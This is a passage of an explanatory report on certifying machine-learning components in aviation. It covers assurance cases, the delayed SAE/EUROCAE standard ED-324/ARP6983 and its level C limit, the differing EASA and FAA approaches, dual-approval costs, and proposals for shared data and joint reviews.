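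If applicants all used the same template for their safety arguments, an assessor could compare their cases more easily and notice a missing part. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes the University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which combines a development process with reusable patterns for such arguments. The paper also describes a safety case with separate arguments for the data, the design and training of the network, and its testing. However, a template does not determine whether 300 test landings are enough or 300,000 are needed.

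Both criticisms are serious, but they are better reasons to control how people write and review assurance cases than to abandon them. For a neural network, the alternative is a checklist that it cannot fully meet. Developers could agree on error limits with the authority before they see the test results, which would leave less room for favourable interpretation. A separate team could also list reasons each claim might be false, called *defeaters*, and the developers would have to answer them. Paul and colleagues cite a study that has already used defeaters with the Overarching Properties.

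Assessors also need practice, and a level A system is a poor choice for it because accepting a weak argument there does more harm. EASA initially excludes learned parts at levels A and B, so its assessors would start with less critical systems.

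## The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 and the cooperation it depends on

Assessors can judge conventional software fairly consistently because they all work from DO-178C, which an international committee wrote and both the FAA and EASA accept. Since June 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a counterpart for learned components. SAE calls the committee G-34 and the document ARP6983, while EUROCAE calls them WG-114 and ED-324. The standard was still unpublished in early December 2026, when EUROCAE's web page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

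### Seven years of drafting

The committee was supposed to publish a comparison of machine learning with the existing standards within six months, but this report, the *Statement of Concerns*, took 22 months. A 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques followed in December 2024. SAE International notes that the taxonomy is not meant to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. So far, the committee has published a list of problems and a set of definitions, but no method that a developer could follow.

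The joint committee's members come from companies, authorities and universities. Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales chair the European group, and David Redman of the research cooperative AVSI edits its documents. EASA, the FAA and Brazil's aviation authority send liaisons. About 40 members met in Brazil in December 2023 and more than 100 joined online, according to SAE Update (2024). By then the committee was aiming for a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the smallest version worth releasing.

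Even that has been slow. In slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE reported about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the date to the third quarter. The April issue of EUROCAE's magazine, *Broadcast #24* (2026), kept that date and reported that the group had resolved every formal objection. By June, a workshop slide in *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of the year. The committee next meets on 7 December, so another delay would not be surprising.

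Seven years is not unusual for such work. In the same magazine, Linda Lavik, who chairs EUROCAE's group on satellite-based landing systems, says that its standard for ground stations took about a decade. But machine learning changes faster than ground stations. Two years before the committee started, Reluplex needed hours to prove a property of one small collision avoidance network, while most current tools need about a minute or less.

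EUROCAE also lists several supporting documents.

| Document | EUROCAE's target date |
|---|---|
| Human factors (ER-043) | 31 December 2026 |
| Information security | 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting information for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Use cases | 30 June 2027 |
| Reinforcement learning, with an analysis of gaps in ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |

The delay to the use cases may matter most. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish them in the second quarter of 2026, at about the same time as the standard. They are now due six months after the standard, so the first developers to use ED-324 will have its objectives but no worked examples, which would have been the natural place to show how much evidence is enough.

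### A layer between the system and its software

The committee circulates its drafts only to members. The main exception was EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which let non-members register to read and comment on the draft between August and mid-September. Otherwise, outsiders depend on what members have published in papers, slides and a series of videos. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who draw on the draft to compare the American and European approaches, warn that only the final text will count, so the details below may change.

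The draft leaves the existing standards unchanged and adds a layer between the systems standard and the software and hardware standards. This layer covers the *machine learning constituent*, a term the draft shares with EASA's guidance. Developers treat each constituent as a single unit for assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the layer to DO-297, which has a similar intermediate role for computers that run several aircraft functions at once.

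A constituent can be larger or smaller than a single item of software or hardware. A camera landing aid might run its network on one chip and prepare the images in separate software, so its constituent would contain both items. The cruise-altitude adviser is a small network inside a larger program, so its constituent would be only part of one software item.

The runway alignment system shows why the grouping is useful. If the aircraft's software shrank images differently from the software used in training, it could still meet its written requirements and the network could still pass its tests, but together they would fail to detect the white line. A developer who has to verify the two as one constituent is much more likely to notice the mismatch. For the same reason, Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers can't check item by item whether the installed model still behaves like the trained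 one, and have to check this after integration into the system or the larger software.

Development under the draft standard follows much the same steps as EASA's W-shaped process. In EUROCAE's public video *AI in Aviation* (2025), committee members from EASA, Airbus and the contractor KBR discuss how the draft relates to EASA's concept paper. Members from Boeing and Collins discuss formal methods in another public video. Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, also expects these methods to play a large role.

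The committee treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect. A model that makes statistical errors can still be correct, because the requirement can allow for them. If the requirement lets a network miss 2 percent of signs, a network that misses 1 percent is correct. The difficult part is justifying the 2 percent. Pai, a member of the committee, shows one way to do this in the derivation for the emergency braking system.

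### Why the first issue stops at level C

The first issue of the standard covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before delivery. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but only if the hazard assessment leads to level C or lower, or to the corresponding grades for ground equipment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. The committee works by consensus and the authorities take part, so it could hardly have gone further than they would accept, and EASA excludes learned parts at those levels. The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, which is reasonable when nobody can yet show that the data for a camera system are complete.

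The limit seems to apply to the item that contains the model, not to the whole aircraft function. If so, a developer could use the standard for a level C network checked by a level A monitor, as in the taxiing system. But an authority would first have to accept that the monitor justifies level C for the network, and the draft's limit does not settle that.

Other EUROCAE groups are working on related texts. One is writing a software standard for lower-risk aviation, partly because some small aircraft need something between levels C and D, and it intends to cover AI. Another may add machine learning to the standard for remote control towers, where it could help controllers track aircraft on camera. The groups will have to coordinate, or a small manufacturer could get different advice about the same network from two documents.

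### What EASA and the FAA want changed

According to SAE Update, the draft had "robust backing" from the regulators at the end of 2023. By 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues were reporting that EASA and the FAA had specific concerns.

EASA worried that the standard would come too late for its rulemaking. The rule it proposed in November 2025 refers to the draft standard, and so relies partly on a text that is not final. The delay has done less harm than it might have, because EASA's rule was also unfinished in September 2026.

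EASA also set conditions for recognising the standard, which must keep air traffic systems in scope, cover constituents and models from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice based on several use cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not explain the air traffic condition, but EASA's planned rules cover ground equipment as well as aircraft, so EASA would need another standard if this one covered only aircraft. The FAA has less need for a standard that covers air traffic systems, since its AI roadmap deals only with aircraft and related systems used in flight.

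The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work and says too little about how to evaluate the model they deliver. The agency would prefer requirements based on its six characteristics.

The runway sign reader gives some support to both sides. An assessor could learn from the development record, but not from the high test score, that the researchers had tuned the network to the test images. The FAA can reply that the researchers met every process objective they considered without showing that the network could read real signs.

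The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. The draft already includes verification of the trained model against its requirements, and the committee describes its approach as performance-based. The committee could also require every developer to set a limit for each of the FAA's characteristics and report the finished model's result. It would not have to choose the limits, which would differ between a cruise adviser and a landing aid.

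### Standards first or applications first

Europe's approach, which Bezzecchi and colleagues call "standards first", lets a company read what EASA expects before designing anything. But EASA can ask for evidence that nobody knows how to produce, as it did with generalisation bounds for large networks. The FAA's "applications first" approach avoids this because the FAA and a real applicant must agree on evidence the applicant can supply. The agreement covers only one product, though, and Collins' competitors cannot see how much evidence the FAA accepted.

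Neither approach has clearly proved more successful, since EASA does not appear to have approved any learned component and the FAA has approved only a method for one small network. In principle the two could complement each other, with American projects providing worked examples for the European objectives, but only if those examples are published.

### What a second approval would cost

A manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic needs both authorities to accept its product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect that separate processes would raise costs dramatically and probably keep machine learning off aircraft altogether. They give no figures, and the claim that it would be kept off aircraft seems too strong for products that sell in large numbers.

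In an invented example, approving a network costs $5 million, and a second authority makes the developer repeat 60 percent of the work for another $3 million. The second approval adds $60 per drone if the developer sells 50,000 drones, but $6,000 per helicopter if it sells 500 helicopters. Bezzecchi and two co-authors work for companies that make helicopters or avionics, so their concern is understandable.

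Much of the technical evidence could serve both authorities. A single set of test landings can support EASA's objective on performance and the FAA's characteristic of expected error. The developer has more work when the authorities want different changes. If EASA asks for more images of snow, the developer has to retrain the network, and the FAA is then reviewing an outdated version.

The usual way to avoid this is for both authorities to accept the same standard, as they did with DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the authorities to be ready to endorse ED-324 as soon as it appears. In one encouraging case, EASA named a EUROCAE guide to endurance tests for electric and hybrid engines as a proposed means of compliance about ten months after publication. At that pace, ED-324 would reach the same stage around the end of October 2027 if it comes out this month.

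The FAA and EASA could also recognise each other's findings under the US–EU safety agreement. AVweb reported that at their June 2026 conference they agreed to work on common approval pathways for advanced technologies, but this is not yet an arrangement for accepting neural networks approved by the other side. Such an arrangement would also have to deal with the AI Act, which requires EASA to consider matters such as bias that the FAA considers only when they affect safety.

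### The manufacturers' position

The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents American manufacturers, supports mutual recognition in its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, so that a company can design in one jurisdiction and sell everywhere. It also wants authorities to begin with low-risk uses and add new rules only where there are genuine gaps. This is close to the FAA's approach. AIA warns that authorities that move too quickly may create rules that nobody can harmonise later, whereas EASA worries that the standard will come too late.

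One of AIA's more debatable principles is that AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. This is fair for the safety target. If a landing aid may mislead the pilot at most once in 100,000 hours, that limit should apply whether or not the aid uses a neural network. But the developer of a network may need different evidence to show that it meets the limit, because nobody can trace its weights to requirements. AIA accepts new means of compliance where necessary, so the disagreement would be about when they are necessary.

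AIA also wants authorities to regulate the system rather than the model. This works when the rest of the system can catch the model's errors, as a pilot can with bad advice on cruising altitude. When the rest of the system can't catch them, testing the whole system is not enough to show that it meets the strictest targets, so assessors have to examine the model and its data.

AIA's claim that current certification will be "largely suitable" for models that stay fixed after training is the hardest to defend. Research by Dmitriev and colleagues in Munich, which was not a response to AIA, supports the claim at level D but not at level C. The industry's own *Statement of Concerns* also counts against it. AIA's principle would be sound if limited to level D and to simple networks whose correct outputs are already known.

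### Shared data and published cases

Even if a standard requires representative data, developers still have to obtain it, and few companies can afford to record and label enough images alone. Manufacturers and airlines could contribute recordings, universities could label and maintain them, and public funds could pay for the work, as they did for MLEAP.

Companies have good reasons to refuse to share their images. The images are a large investment, and those that their products get wrong show what the products can't do. A company might also worry about liability if someone else trains a network on its wrong labels. Bezzecchi and colleagues propose that European and American research programmes share their findings openly, which is useful but doesn't extend to sharing the data.

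Publishing a test set creates another problem, because developers can train on it. A neutral laboratory could keep some of the images secret and run each company's network on them. The company would receive the network's error rate under each set of conditions and a few examples of its failures. The hidden images would remain useful for the next applicant.

Test problems are easier to share because they need not reveal a product. Collins has contributed one to the annual verification competition, and the simplified collision avoidance systems are open to anyone. But these problems have only a few numerical inputs. Developers of camera systems would benefit more from a public problem with real runway images, a stated operational design domain and a required error rate.

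Companies have shared more of their thinking than their evidence. The members of AVSI's AFE 87 research project agreed to publish its report in 2020 to encourage further work. They had asked what performance objectives a learned system should meet, how to tell whether training data are correct and complete, when to retrain and by how much, and when a monitor cannot work. All four questions are still at least partly open.

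Another joint effort is DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a project at the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse. Its certification group wrote the 2021 white paper on machine learning in certified systems, which covers aerospace, rail and cars. The SAE and EUROCAE committee used the paper as a source for ED-324.

Developers lack a complete public case with its evidence. The FAA's report on Daedalean's landing system comes closest, but it covers research that did not end in an approval. Collins went through a real negotiation, but its evidence is confidential. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that authorities get around this by publishing more detailed policy papers for common uses. An authority could combine what it learned from several applicants without exposing any one of them. The papers would need to include numbers, such as how many independent test cases the authority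 accepted, to add much to the existing objectives.

### Joint approvals, reviewers and service records

Bezzecchi and colleagues also propose pilot projects in which the FAA and EASA review a product together. Daedalean worked with both authorities, but on separate projects, so they never had to reach a joint decision. The cruise-altitude adviser would be a good candidate for a joint review because its errors do little harm, the old algorithm supplies the right answers, and the FAA has already agreed to a method. Collins would have to show EASA the same confidential file and pay for the extra work, and each authority would remain responsible for its own decision.

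A joint project would also train reviewers. At present, authorities and companies mostly learn from each other at meetings. The FAA has held technical exchanges with industry since 2022, and the programme for EASA's AI conference included talks by the FAA and the standards committee, as well as workshops on AI assurance (EASA, 2025). These meetings spread ideas but don't show whether two assessors would reach the same decision. The authorities could test this with little effort by giving two teams the same anonymised safety file and comparing their objections. If one team asked for 300 test landings and the other for 30,000, the guidance would need more work.

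The supply of experts is a harder constraint. The committee, the authorities and the research projects all want time from engineers who understand both certification and neural networks, and companies need the same engineers for their products. Many of them work for future applicants. The committee needs their knowledge, but an authority needs enough experts of its own to challenge them.

Once products are flying, companies could pool their service records. In June the FAA and EASA agreed to expand the sharing of operational data to support future rules, according to Airport Industry-News. Pooling could save years for learned components. Suppose five airlines each record 60 independent encounters without a failure. Each airline alone can show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. Combining their 300 encounters lowers that limit to about 1 percent.

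The airlines can combine their records only if they fly the same version of the network in similar conditions and record failures in the same way. If each airline has the network retrained for its own airports, there are five networks with 60 encounters each. Airlines may also hesitate to report errors that could embarrass them or be used against them in court. Before the first products enter service, the authorities would have to agree on a common record that includes the software version, the conditions and the type of each error, because nobody can reconstruct those details years later.
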